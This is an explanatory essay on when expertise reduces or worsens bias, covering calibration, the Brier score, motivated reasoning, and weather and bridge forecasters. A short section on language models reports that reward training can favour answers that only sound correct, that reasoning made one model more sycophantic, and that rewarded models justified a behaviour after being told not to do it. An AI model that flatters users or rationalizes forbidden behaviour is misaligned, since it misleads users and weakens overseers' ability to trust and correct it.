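# When expertise reduces bias and when it makes bias worse

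## What it means for expertise to reduce bias

People consult experts because they expect judgments that are closer to the facts and less swayed by hope or loyalty. Research on judgment finds that some experts meet this expectation and others don't. Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts who do. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, found that forecasters in the United States could state reliable probabilities. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when those forecasters gave rain a 90% chance, it rained 90% of the time. The standard counterexample is people skilled in politics or argument, who can be the most one-sided of all because they know more facts than other people and are better at picking the ones that suit them.

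Both groups have years of practice and know more than the public, so the amount an expert knows is not enough to identify which group they belong to. Other factors can, but which ones depends on what "expert" and "bias" mean, and this literature uses each word in more than one sense.

### Who counts as an expert

Larrick and Feiler define expertise as knowledge of a particular field, acquired through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance in that field. This excludes people whose record rests on a few lucky guesses, because they can't reliably repeat it. It also excludes the astrologer (their example) who reasons consistently about the stars but whose predictions bear no relation to what happens. The definition also ties skill to one field, so being good at escaping checkmate doesn't make someone better at detecting fraud.

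A looser definition of expertise relies on reputation among colleagues. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains that researchers who study professionals at work often have to use this definition. Fire captains, for example, have no ratings like those chess federations give players, so researchers ask other firefighters, who can say whether a fire would have spread less under a different captain. Their opinions have some value because they have seen the results.

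An expert's reputation can be a poor guide to their accuracy. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked 123 specialists in medicine, ecology and related fields to predict how well they and their peers would answer factual questions from their own area. People's ratings of themselves agreed closely with their peers' ratings of them, but the ratings had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy in any of the six workshops. The groups were small, with 13 to 25 people and five to ten questions each, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. In four of the workshops, the better-regarded people did come somewhat closer to the truth on their first answers. Still, a record of past answers would be better evidence for choosing an adviser than title and years of service.

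Many studies report that experts did no better than novices, but Larrick and Feiler point out that the "experts" in these studies are people with credentials or a reputation. Under the strict definition, people who do no better than novices at a task lack expertise in it, so these studies don't show that expertise fails.

### Bias, random error and calibration

A surveyor who values every house 10% too high has a directional bias, meaning that the errors lean consistently toward one conclusion. A second surveyor who also misses by 10%, but too high as often as too low, makes random errors. Over fifty houses, the random errors largely cancel out, while the first surveyor's total is still 10% too high.

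Expertise reduces bias when it shrinks the systematic error in a professional's judgments. A lower total error doesn't by itself show this, because practice can also make judgments more accurate by making them more consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from a personality test. Goldberg then fitted a formula to each clinician that reproduced how that clinician weighted the test's scales. On new cases, the formulas almost always did better than the clinicians they were modeled on. Each formula kept its clinician's bias and removed only the inconsistency, which is the tendency to judge the same case differently on different days.

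Overconfidence turns up almost everywhere, and detecting it requires asking people how sure they are. Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely occur. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes two kinds of miscalibration. If only 70% of the statements someone calls 80% likely prove true, that person is overconfident; if 95% do, the person is underconfident. A single forecast can't show whether someone is well calibrated, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. In the studies the paper reviewed, people were overconfident at most tasks, and weather forecasters were the encouraging exception.

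Experts can make more accurate estimates than novices and still be about as overconfident. Larrick and Feiler cite a comparison in which information technology professionals estimated facts about their own industry more accurately than students did, but also gave narrower ranges around their estimates. Both groups meant their ranges to contain the true value 90% of the time, but both groups' ranges contained it less than half the time.

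### What experience has to offer

Experience can correct a bias only if the field has valid cues, which are observable signs reliably related to the outcome, and people have some way to learn them. Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew, but they identified the signs when interviewers took them back through particular cases. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock traders have very few valid cues to learn, even after years of watching prices, because if public information could predict how a share would do, the price would already reflect it.

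Feedback is information about how a judgment turned out. Larrick and Feiler say that people learn best from it when it is quick, clear and accurate and they get a great many tries. They compare the ideal to a video game. People rarely get such feedback at work. A manager who hires people learns how the recruits perform, but not how the rejected candidates would have performed. If the manager favours graduates of famous universities and the recruits do well, that is little evidence that the preference is right, because the rejected candidates might have done just as well.

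Feedback can also leave an expert's confidence unchanged. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, and statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He remained just as convinced that he understood each new candidate. Based on cases like this, Kahneman and Klein recommend disregarding how sure an expert feels and checking whether the field has valid cues and whether the expert has had the chance to learn them.

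### Wanting to be right and wanting a conclusion

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a wish to reach a certain conclusion shapes how a person seeks, weighs or recalls evidence. For example, Larrick and Feiler note that people readily credit their successes to their own judgment and blame their failures on circumstances, a habit that can make even the best feedback useless.

The standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), separates two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Kunda applied the term "motivated reasoning" to both, but people now usually associate it with a problem that only directional goals create.

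Accuracy goals can reduce bias. In several experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions. In some of these experiments, the expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. But wanting to be right reduces bias only if people also have a better way of reasoning, recognise it as better and can use it at will. Otherwise, extra effort can do harm. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their judgments gave more weight than others to irrelevant information.

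Kunda argues that a directional goal, the wish to reach a particular conclusion, biases reasoning only within limits. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". For example, someone who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more easily than failures and thinks up reasons why a person of their temperament should succeed. They then feel that the conclusion is justified, and don't notice that they might have found support for the opposite one if they had searched their memory with a different hope.

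Rationalization is a close relative. It means giving reasons for a conclusion that one settled on other grounds. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, imagine a customer, Dana, whom a newspaper seller hands a $20 bill in place of a $1 bill. Dana wants to keep it. The reasons follow: a man who cannot count change should not be selling papers, and last week's papers were wet anyway. Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests for such cases. Take away the reasons, and ask whether the belief would survive on some other excuse. Then take away the wish, and ask whether the same reasons would still seem good enough. Dana fails both, since she would have thought it plainly wrong for someone else to keep the money. (A narrower usage, that of Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, covers only actions: a person acts first and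 afterwards invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational.)

Starting from a conclusion can be reasonable. A reader who hears that ice cream manufacturers have found that ice cream lengthens life has good grounds to look for a flaw in their study. It is rationalization only when the motive for reaching the conclusion is not evidence for it. An expert who is rationalizing does not hold the belief because of the stated reasons, so a critic who refutes them will usually just hear new ones.

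### Two expectations of skill

We might expect skill to correct error, because a skilled person knows more valid cues, has better methods and can spot weak arguments, including their own. Kunda's work on accuracy goals gives this some support, since wanting to be right helps only people who have good methods.

The rival view is that expertise helps people defend conclusions they already favor. The reasoning comes from Kunda's work on directional goals. If people can believe what they like only as far as they can justify it, then people who are better at justifying beliefs have more freedom to believe what they like. Schwitzgebel and Ellis remark that a professional ethicist who wanted to steal a library book could find a plausible excuse in half a dozen ethical theories. The law scholar Dan Kahan argues in Discover Magazine's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that goals can steer slow, systematic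 analysis as well as gut reactions, and that expert scientists are at least sometimes more critical of evidence for conclusions they dislike.

That argument is less decisive than it looks. People try to satisfy a dispassionate observer they imagine, and an expert presumably imagines a more demanding one than a novice does. Kunda also notes that people often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments for them are strong, and an expert is better placed to recognise a strong argument. Skill thus gives people more excuses but also raises the standard an excuse has to meet, and the theory doesn't predict which effect is larger. The two might even cancel out. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite a review in which people's tendency to favour their own side was largely independent of their intelligence. The balance probably depends on the field. Answers to moral and philosophical questions, they observe,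 can rarely be corrected in a straightforward way from outside, so a bad excuse in those fields may never be refuted.

### The same question for language models

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and developers shape much of its behaviour by reward. The model writes several answers to a request, and a scoring procedure grades them. The developers' software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make text like the high-scoring answers more likely and text like the low-scoring answers less likely. The software repeats this many times. The training signal is whatever the scores depend on, such as whether a person liked the answer or whether it proved correct. Training strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, whether the model found the truth or only sounded as if it had. Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so the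 question about experts applies to them too. A model that reasons better may be better at finding its errors or better at finding excuses.

Early evidence is mixed. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, all now old, for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with an opinion that the user mentions. Written reasoning generally reduced sycophancy, but it made one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more sycophantic on questions with a correct answer. When models did give in, their reasoning sometimes contained miscalculations or one-sided arguments that supported the user's view. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that work with images as well as text, found no consistent relationship between the length of the reasoning and sycophancy in the answer. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that models rewarded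 for a behaviour wrote plausible justifications for it when later instructions forbade it.

### The order of the checks

Anyone deciding what to expect from an expert can work through five checks. The first is whether the expert has shown less bias than a novice on the same judgments, measured against known outcomes. A good record on this check is stronger evidence than anything else. Often no such record exists, and one has to rely instead on the conditions under which the expert learned.

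The next check is whether the domain can be learned at all, because feedback won't help if there are no valid cues. If it can be learned, the questions are what the feedback shows, which cases it leaves out, and which of the expert's judgments it covers. Kahneman and Klein think it normal for professionals to be expert in some parts of their work and not in others, as with auditors who are reliable on accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud. The last check is what the expert is rewarded for, since someone with every chance to learn may still be paid for persuading people. Where the job gives no useful feedback, someone may be able to supply it. The checks are much the same for a language model, except that the training signal is both the feedback and the reward.

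## How to measure whether skill has reduced a bias

The first check is to compare experts with novices on the same judgments once the outcomes are known. An expert can make smaller errors overall without being less biased, so researchers separate bias from the rest of the error to avoid mistaking a gain in knowledge for a reduction in bias.

### Drawing a calibration curve

A calibration curve is a graph of how often events happen at each level of stated probability. In the method Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, a researcher collects many probability judgments on questions whose answers are known or soon will be, then groups similar judgments, such as all those between 60% and 69%. The researcher plots how often the event happened in each group against the group's average stated probability. For a perfectly calibrated person, every point falls on the diagonal.

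The shape of the calibration curve helps distinguish a directional bias from overconfidence. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 rain forecasts, and their probabilities were too high across most of the range, which shows a bias toward predicting rain. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect the forecasters were hedging, since people complain less about carrying an umbrella for nothing than about getting wet without one. In a set of 4,138 forecasts from 1962, the probabilities were too low at the bottom of the range and too high at the top, so those forecasters were overconfident whether they expected rain or dry weather.

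A calibration curve needs a lot of data. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when the right figure is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. On a test of 100 questions, this person could have as much as a one in two chance of looking perfectly calibrated. The choice of questions can also make a short test misleading. If most people wrongly believe that potatoes come from Ireland, a quiz with several questions like that will make almost anyone look overconfident.

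### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score is the average squared gap, across all of a forecaster's predictions, between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 (0.2 squared) if it rains and 0.64 (0.8 squared) if it stays dry.

Suppose three forecasters cover the same 100 days, 50 of them rainy. Forecaster A gives an 80% chance of rain on 50 days, 40 of which are rainy, and a 20% chance on the other 50, 10 of which are rainy. A's Brier score is 0.16. Forecaster B sorts the days into the same two groups but says 95% and 5%, and scores 0.1825. Forecaster C says 50% every day and scores 0.25.

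The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event happened, here 50%. Base-rate uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, or 0.25, and it is the same for everyone who forecasts these days. To get the calibration error, take each group of identical forecasts, square the gap between the stated probability and how often it rained, and average over all the days. For B that gap is 0.15 in both groups, which gives 0.0225. Discrimination is the average squared gap between how often it rained in each group and the base rate. A and B both separated the days into a group with 80% rain and a group with 20%, so both get 0.3 squared, or 0.09. (Meteorologists call the last two terms reliability and resolution.)

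The table adds a fourth forecaster, D, who sorts the days as well as A but whose forecasts are always ten points too high. Mean error is the average forecast minus the base rate.

| Forecaster | Says | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 95% or 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.15 | 0 |
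| C | always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 90% or 30% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | +0.10 |

Suppose C is a novice and B is the same person ten years later. The person's Brier score has improved from 0.25 to 0.1825, entirely because of better discrimination, but they have gone from perfect calibration to clear overconfidence. Anyone who looked only at the total score would conclude that experience had removed a bias, when it had produced one. The opposite mistake is to look only at calibration and prefer C, whose forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

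The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that people get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes that rain is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 if they report 80% and 0.1825 if they report 95%. Developers can use such rules as rewards for language models for the same reason.

Brier scores from different sets of cases are hard to compare. In a desert town where it rains on 10% of days, a person who says 10% every day scores 0.09, much better than A, while knowing nothing about any particular day. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, ran into this problem when they checked almost 13 million American rain forecasts. It rained on nearly a third of the whole days that one company forecast, but in just over a fifth of the twelve-hour periods that its rivals forecast. The company therefore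 faced more base-rate uncertainty and would have had a worse Brier score even with equal skill. A skill score corrects for this. It is one minus the ratio of the Brier score to the base-rate uncertainty. A gets 0.36, B gets 0.27, and both C and the person in the desert get zero.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error is a simpler measure, common in machine learning research. It is the average absolute gap between stated probability and actual frequency, with each group of forecasts weighted by its size. The psychologists Adams and Adams proposed the same formula in 1961 under another name. For B it is 0.15, so B's probabilities are off by 15 percentage points on average.

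This measure doesn't capture discrimination, so A and C both score zero. It also leaves out the sign of the error, so overconfidence and underconfidence can produce the same score. A forecaster who said 65% and 35% on the days when B said 95% and 5% would also get 0.15, for being underconfident. The result also depends on how the researcher groups the forecasts. If all 100 of B's forecasts are in a single group, the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 50%, so the error is zero. A report that an expert has a low expected calibration error is of little use without the curve and a measure of discrimination.

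### Three kinds of overconfidence

So far "overconfident" has meant stating probabilities that are too extreme. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that researchers had used the word for three different things. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five answers out of ten right when she got three. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high against other people, like a student who thinks he came top when half the class beat him. Overprecision is being too sure that your beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, which is the test the information technology professionals failed.

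Moore and Healy measured all three in one experiment. They gave 82 people 18 ten-question quizzes, which were a mix of easy, medium and hard. After each quiz, people stated how likely they thought each possible score was, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. Overestimation was a person's expected score minus their actual score, and overplacement was their expected lead over the other participant minus their actual lead.

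On hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores by 0.79 of a question but underestimated how well they did relative to another participant by 1.36 questions. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores by 0.22 of a question and overestimated their relative performance by 0.48. Only overprecision, or being too sure of one's estimates, appeared at every level of difficulty. When people gave a range they were about 90% sure contained the true score, it did so 73% of the time.

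Moore and Healy's explanation doesn't depend on vanity. Before a quiz, people expected to get a little over five questions right. Afterwards they knew roughly how they had done, but had a much rougher idea of how others had done. A sensible person with rough information stays fairly close to the original expectation. People who got nearly everything right therefore guessed a bit low for themselves and lower still for others, so they overestimated their lead. By the same reasoning, people who took a very hard quiz would guess a bit high for themselves and higher still for others, and so underestimate how well they had done by comparison.

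This matters for any comparison of experts with novices, because skill makes a task easier. Moore and Healy point to driving, where beginners tend to think they are worse than average and experienced drivers tend to think they are better. Researchers studying the same people might report that practice makes them modest if they measured overestimation, or conceited if they measured overplacement. For most advice, overprecision is the kind to check, because a client needs to know how far off the expert's estimate might be. Knowledge did reduce overprecision, as people's ranges contained the true score 55% of the time before they took the quiz and about 85% afterwards.

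Questions like "Is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone, and how sure are you?" can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer also means overestimating the chance that it is right. Most older studies of overestimation used this kind of question.

### Testing for a lean toward one conclusion

An expert can be overconfident in any of the three ways without leaning toward a favoured conclusion. Forecaster B is overconfident but doesn't favour rain, while D does favour rain. When outcomes are available, mean error can reveal such a lean, but only if the researcher sorts the cases by which result the expert wants. For example, a political analyst might give her own party's candidates a 60% chance in 50 races and the other party's candidates a 40% chance in 50 different races. If half the candidates in each group win, her mean error over all 100 races is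 zero, and her calibration curve looks like ordinary overconfidence. Sorting the races by party shows that her forecasts are ten percentage points too high for her own side and ten points too low for the other.

Many questions never get a clear outcome. To measure bias on these questions, researchers usually give two groups evidence that differs only in whether it supports the conclusion people like or the opposite one. If people find the evidence more convincing when it supports the conclusion they like, the size of that difference is a possible measure of directional bias. Researchers can then check whether the difference is larger or smaller among skilled people.

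*Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes an example that Dan Kahan published in 2013. Americans took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. Kahan told one group that people who accept climate change score higher on the test, which implied that they are more open-minded, and told another group that sceptics score higher. People on the left rated the test as more valid in the first case, and people on the right in the second. The difference was largest among the highest scorers. The motivated-numeracy experiment, on how people read a table of figures about gun control, has the same basic design and is often cited for the same conclusion, that skill makes bias worse.

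### The prior-belief objection

Reversing the conclusion changes both whether people like the result and whether it fits what they already believe. Even a person with no political wishes should be more suspicious of a study that contradicts a great deal of other evidence. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand make this objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), and extend it to experiments that vary which party endorses a claim.

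Confidence in a claim can widen the gap between how a reader rates studies that support it and studies that contradict it, even if the reader doesn't want the claim to be true. Suppose a sound study always reaches the right conclusion, an unsound one is right half the time, and readers initially give a new study an even chance of being sound. By Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should move a belief, a novice who is 60% sure the claim is true should think a supporting study 55% likely to be sound and a contradicting one 44% likely. An expert who is 99% sure should arrive at 66% and 2%. The gap is about 10 points for the novice and 64 for the expert.

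So we should expect a larger difference among skilled people if they simply hold firmer beliefs, and the difference alone can't show that skill increases motivated reasoning. It can't rule it out either, because the expert's 99% confidence might rest on hundreds of good studies or on years of reading only agreeable ones.

### Designs that answer the objection

One method is to measure people's beliefs first and then calculate how far new evidence should move them. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin and colleagues asked 501 Americans how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each answer, participants saw a message reading TRUE or FALSE, which they knew had a two-in-three chance of being right. Later they judged the statements again. Someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75%, because the message doubles the odds that the statement is true, from 3:2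 to 3:1.

People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test ended up somewhat closer to the correct figure, both in this study and in a second one of about 1,000 people. In the first study, high scorers also moved further than low scorers after welcome messages and less far after unwelcome ones. Taken alone, this looks like the effect Kahan reported. But low scorers had erred in the opposite direction, moving too far after unwelcome messages and not far enough after welcome ones, so the difference came mostly from high scorers making less of that error. Without the calculated benchmark, the researchers could easily have mistaken greater accuracy for greater bias.

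The weakness of this design is that people who can answer only TRUE or FALSE have little room for clever excuses. The statements also covered topics such as wages and unemployment, whereas Tappin and colleagues note that the strongest disagreements are over entrenched issues such as gun control.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, kept prior beliefs from affecting the result in a different way and did include entrenched issues. People answered factual questions, on topics such as crime and climate change, with a number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher or lower, and judged whether it came from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong. Since they thought higher and lower were equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about which source had sent it. Yet the roughly 1,000 participants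 thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true. Thaler found the same pattern with new participants a year later.

That is good evidence that motive can distort judgment even after accounting for prior beliefs. The method also works for comparing experts with novices. Each person's message is relative to that person's own estimate, so it doesn't matter that the experts know more.

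Both designs use artificial messages. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) used real arguments about American ballot measures and varied the order in which people saw them. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the final belief of someone who follows Bayes' rule. But if people learn which conclusion suits them before they read the arguments, wanting that conclusion may influence how they read them.

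In one experiment with 1,500 people, learning which party's politicians backed a measure had no more effect before people saw the arguments than after. In a second experiment, people had to argue for or against a measure. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, people who argued for the measure were about 7% more likely to back it than people who argued against it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side beforehand. The same design would be easy to use with professionals. For example, a researcher could give expert witnesses a case file before or after telling them which side had hired them, and compare their opinions.

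Little and Nunnari point out that almost no experiment can detect a motive that affects only the beliefs people start with, and not how they treat new evidence. In that case, checking people's judgments against known outcomes is the better test, where there are any.

### What can fake a link between skill and bias

Even a sound measure of bias can give a false result when researchers compare people of different skill. One cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose everyone taking a quiz is equally able and expects to get six questions out of ten. Luck gives some people eight and others four. If a researcher sorts them by score, the "skilled" group has underestimated itself by two and the "unskilled" group has overestimated itself by two, although they all have the same ability and the same insight into it. Researchers can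 remove most of this error by measuring skill with one set of questions and bias with another.

Regression to the mean can also affect experiments that ask for the same belief twice, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time. Tappin and colleagues checked for this by repeating their first study with the messages hidden. The link between reflective thinking and accuracy disappeared, so regression had not caused it.

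Differences in question difficulty can also create a false link between skill and bias. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the same question is easier for an expert. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on each set and were no better calibrated in their own subject. If the psychology questions had been easier for them, they might well have looked less overconfident there, and a reader could have credited their training. A fair comparison of experts with novices requires both groups to get about the same share of questions right, which usually means giving the experts harder ones.

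Veterans may also differ from beginners because of who has left the profession. If 1,000 fund managers picked shares by tossing a coin, each with an even chance of beating the market in any year, and lost their jobs the first time they failed, about 31 would be left after five years, all with perfect records and no skill. Selection can distort a comparison of bias in either direction. If overconfident traders tend to go bankrupt, the remaining veterans will be better calibrated than the newcomers even though none of them learned anything. If bold bets that happen to pay off lead to promotion, the most senior people may be the most overconfident, and experience will seem to be the cause. To rule this out, researchers have to follow the same people from the start of their careers and keep those who leave in the data. If only the survivors are available, the fair test is to use new forecasts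 made after the selection.

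## Check whether the domain can be learned: weather forecasting and bridge

If nobody has kept a record of an expert's past judgments, the next question is whether anyone can learn to make that kind of judgment well. People clearly can in weather forecasting and the card game bridge, where researchers have compared stated probabilities with what happened.

### Rain forecasts in the United States

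The US National Weather Service began including a probability of rain in its public forecasts nationwide in 1965. The Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, had done so since 1955, and government offices in Los Angeles and San Francisco had followed within two years. Both forecasters and the public resisted the national programme at first, according to *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973).

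A 30% chance of rain means a 30% chance that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at a given point in the forecast area during a set period, usually twelve hours. In practice, that point is the official rain gauge.

Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, checked 771 sets of forecasts made by 14 forecasters in St. Louis between November 1972 and March 1973. On average, the probability they gave for a typical point in the area was within 0.2 percentage points of how often it rained at the area's 20 gauges. Their low probabilities were slightly too high and their high ones slightly too low, which shows mild underconfidence rather than the usual overconfidence. Murphy and Winkler reported in 1977 that forecasters' probabilities for the day's highest and lowest temperatures were also reliable.

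Later checks were less favorable. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, collected 169,163 forecasts that the Weather Channel, an American television channel and website, made for 42 places over 14 months. In forecasts for the next day or so, probabilities between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low ones were not. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts gave an average chance of 23%, but it rained 18% of the time. From April to September, the average was almost nine percentage points too high.

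The National Weather Service had the opposite fault. In the forecasts that Bickel and colleagues examined, from 2008 to 2010, it gave too little chance of rain. Its three-day forecasts for the warm months averaged 16%, and it rained 22% of the time. Most of the individual probabilities failed the researchers' test of calibration, but the test is very strict with so much data. With 10,000 forecasts of 50%, it allows an error of only 1.3 percentage points. The agency also left very low probabilities off its web page, and the researchers counted each blank as 0%, so some of the shortfall may come from how the agency displayed its forecasts. Adding five points to the next-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would have corrected much of the rest.

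### Long lead times and the lean toward rain

The Weather Channel's forecasts became much worse beyond six days. Its eight-day forecasts were less accurate than forecasting the average frequency of rain every time, and they gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times but a 50% chance only 95 times. Its nine-day forecasts ranged from 0% to 60%, but the actual frequency of rain ranged only from 12% to 32%.

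We can learn little about human experts from these failures, because the channel's meteorologists rarely changed the computer's forecasts for more than six days ahead. Distant forecasts have to be worse at discrimination, but they can still be well calibrated. As Bickel and Kim point out, a forecaster who knows less about next week than about tomorrow can keep the probabilities closer to the average, and they will still match the frequencies.

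The gap between 50% and 60% was deliberate. According to Bickel and colleagues, the Weather Channel avoided 50% because it believed viewers would think the forecaster didn't know. But it rained in only about a fifth of periods, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was much likelier than usual.

Bickel and Kim suggest that the lean toward rain came from how the channel's meteorologists edited forecasts. They changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself, and a program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying figures that would fit the new words. The program counted anything up to 29% as dry, so its adjustments did little to separate 5% from 25%. Another possible explanation is that the channel hedged to avoid complaints, as the Salt Lake City forecasters of 1951 may have done, since it depends on its audience.

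The later data don't fit a constant commercial motive very well either. Between 2008 and 2010 the channel's next-day forecasts were about three points too high in the cool months and less than one point too high in the warm ones, while its forecasts for three to seven days ahead were mostly too low. This doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a company that didn't want its viewers caught in the rain could have cared most about the next day, but a directional bias doesn't prove a motive, even when there is an obvious one.

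### What the forecasters have

Despite these faults, rain forecasters do far better than most professionals whose probabilities anyone has checked. Several features of the job may explain this. Forecasters see many similar cases. The busiest one in St. Louis completed 159 sets of forecasts in under five months. They learn within a day or two whether the gauge caught a hundredth of an inch of rain, which is hard to dispute. They have guidance from computer models that turn weather data into probabilities. They also state their forecasts as numbers, so anyone can count how often it rained after a forecaster said 20%, whereas "a slight chance of rain" is too vague for any outcome to contradict.

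Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) give a theoretical reason to think that knowing the outcomes matters. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, they showed that people who know how every earlier event turned out should always expect their own probabilities to be well calibrated. Without that knowledge, people judging a set of similar events can expect this only if they regard the events as independent of one another. If a forecaster moves to a new city and overestimates how wet it is, the same mistake will affect every forecast, and the forecaster can discover it only from the outcomes.

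Rain forecasters have all these advantages at once, so their success can't show which ones are essential. It helps to look at harder tasks in the same profession, such as predicting hail. Forecasters predict hail less well than rain, although they have the same training and the same habit of stating probabilities. Only some storms produce hail, and it often falls on a narrow strip of land. If that strip is empty farmland, a forecaster who expected hail may never learn that it came. With hail, forecasters therefore have weaker cues, fewer cases to learn from and less certainty about what happened.

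Stewart, Moninger and colleagues (1989), in *Analysis of Expert Judgment in a Hail Forecasting Experiment*, had meteorologists forecast hail from a limited set of cues about each storm. A weighted sum of these cues came close to the meteorologists' forecasts and captured most of their skill, and their other knowledge of storms added little. The experiment withheld much of the information they would have had at work, so it can't show how well they normally forecast hail.

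Rain forecasts offer a cleaner comparison, because the agency, the gauges and the scoring stay the same while the cues get weaker. Always forecasting the average frequency of rain would earn a skill score of zero. In Bickel and colleagues' data, the National Weather Service scored 0.47 for the next day and 0.33 for three days ahead in the cool months. In the warm months, when more of the rain comes from small, short-lived storms, it scored 0.36 and 0.22. Forecasters' skill thus depends on how well the available evidence predicts the outcome, and training and experience can't make up for missing cues.

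### Bridge players

Bridge shows that people can learn a domain in which luck plays a large part. Two pairs of players bid against each other, each player seeing only their own cards, and the winning bid becomes a contract to take a certain number of tricks, or rounds. The pair that made it then finds out within minutes whether it succeeds. Players fail if they bid too high and miss out on points if they bid too low, so judging the chance of success is a large part of the game.

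In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, Gideon Keren (1987) asked expert and amateur players to estimate the probability that the final contract would succeed, then compared their estimates with the results. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

The amateurs also saw the result of every deal, so prompt feedback can't be the whole explanation. Experts have played far more deals, and they know more about what to look for. For example, when a pair is missing five cards of a suit, those cards split three-two between the opponents about 68% of the time. Knowing this lets a player tell whether a failed contract was reckless or sound but unlucky. Without that knowledge, the player may learn nothing from the failure, or learn the wrong thing.

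Selection may also explain some of the difference, because Keren compared two groups at one time and did not follow the same players as they improved. Players who persistently misjudge contracts will lose and may never reach the top level.

### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who expected to disagree, wrote the most influential account of when to trust experienced judgment. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out and changed it only if they saw a problem. They drew on more than a decade of experience to judge how a fire would spread or whether a house was about to collapse. Kahneman had been influenced by a 1954 book in which Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing the predictions of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas.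 The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that both lines of research were right about the people they had studied. People can develop skilled intuition when their field has valid cues and they have had an adequate chance to learn them. Fire commanders meet both conditions reasonably well. Kahneman and Klein place forecasts of individual share prices at the other extreme, along with the long-range political forecasts that Philip Tetlock studied, because forecasters in these areas have almost no valid cues to learn.

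An environment can be uncertain and still offer valid cues. Kahneman and Klein give the example of poker, and bridge is another. A good player loses many hands but makes choices that improve the odds. Cues are valid if they have a stable relationship to the probabilities of different outcomes, so widely varying outcomes alone are not a reason to dismiss an expert.

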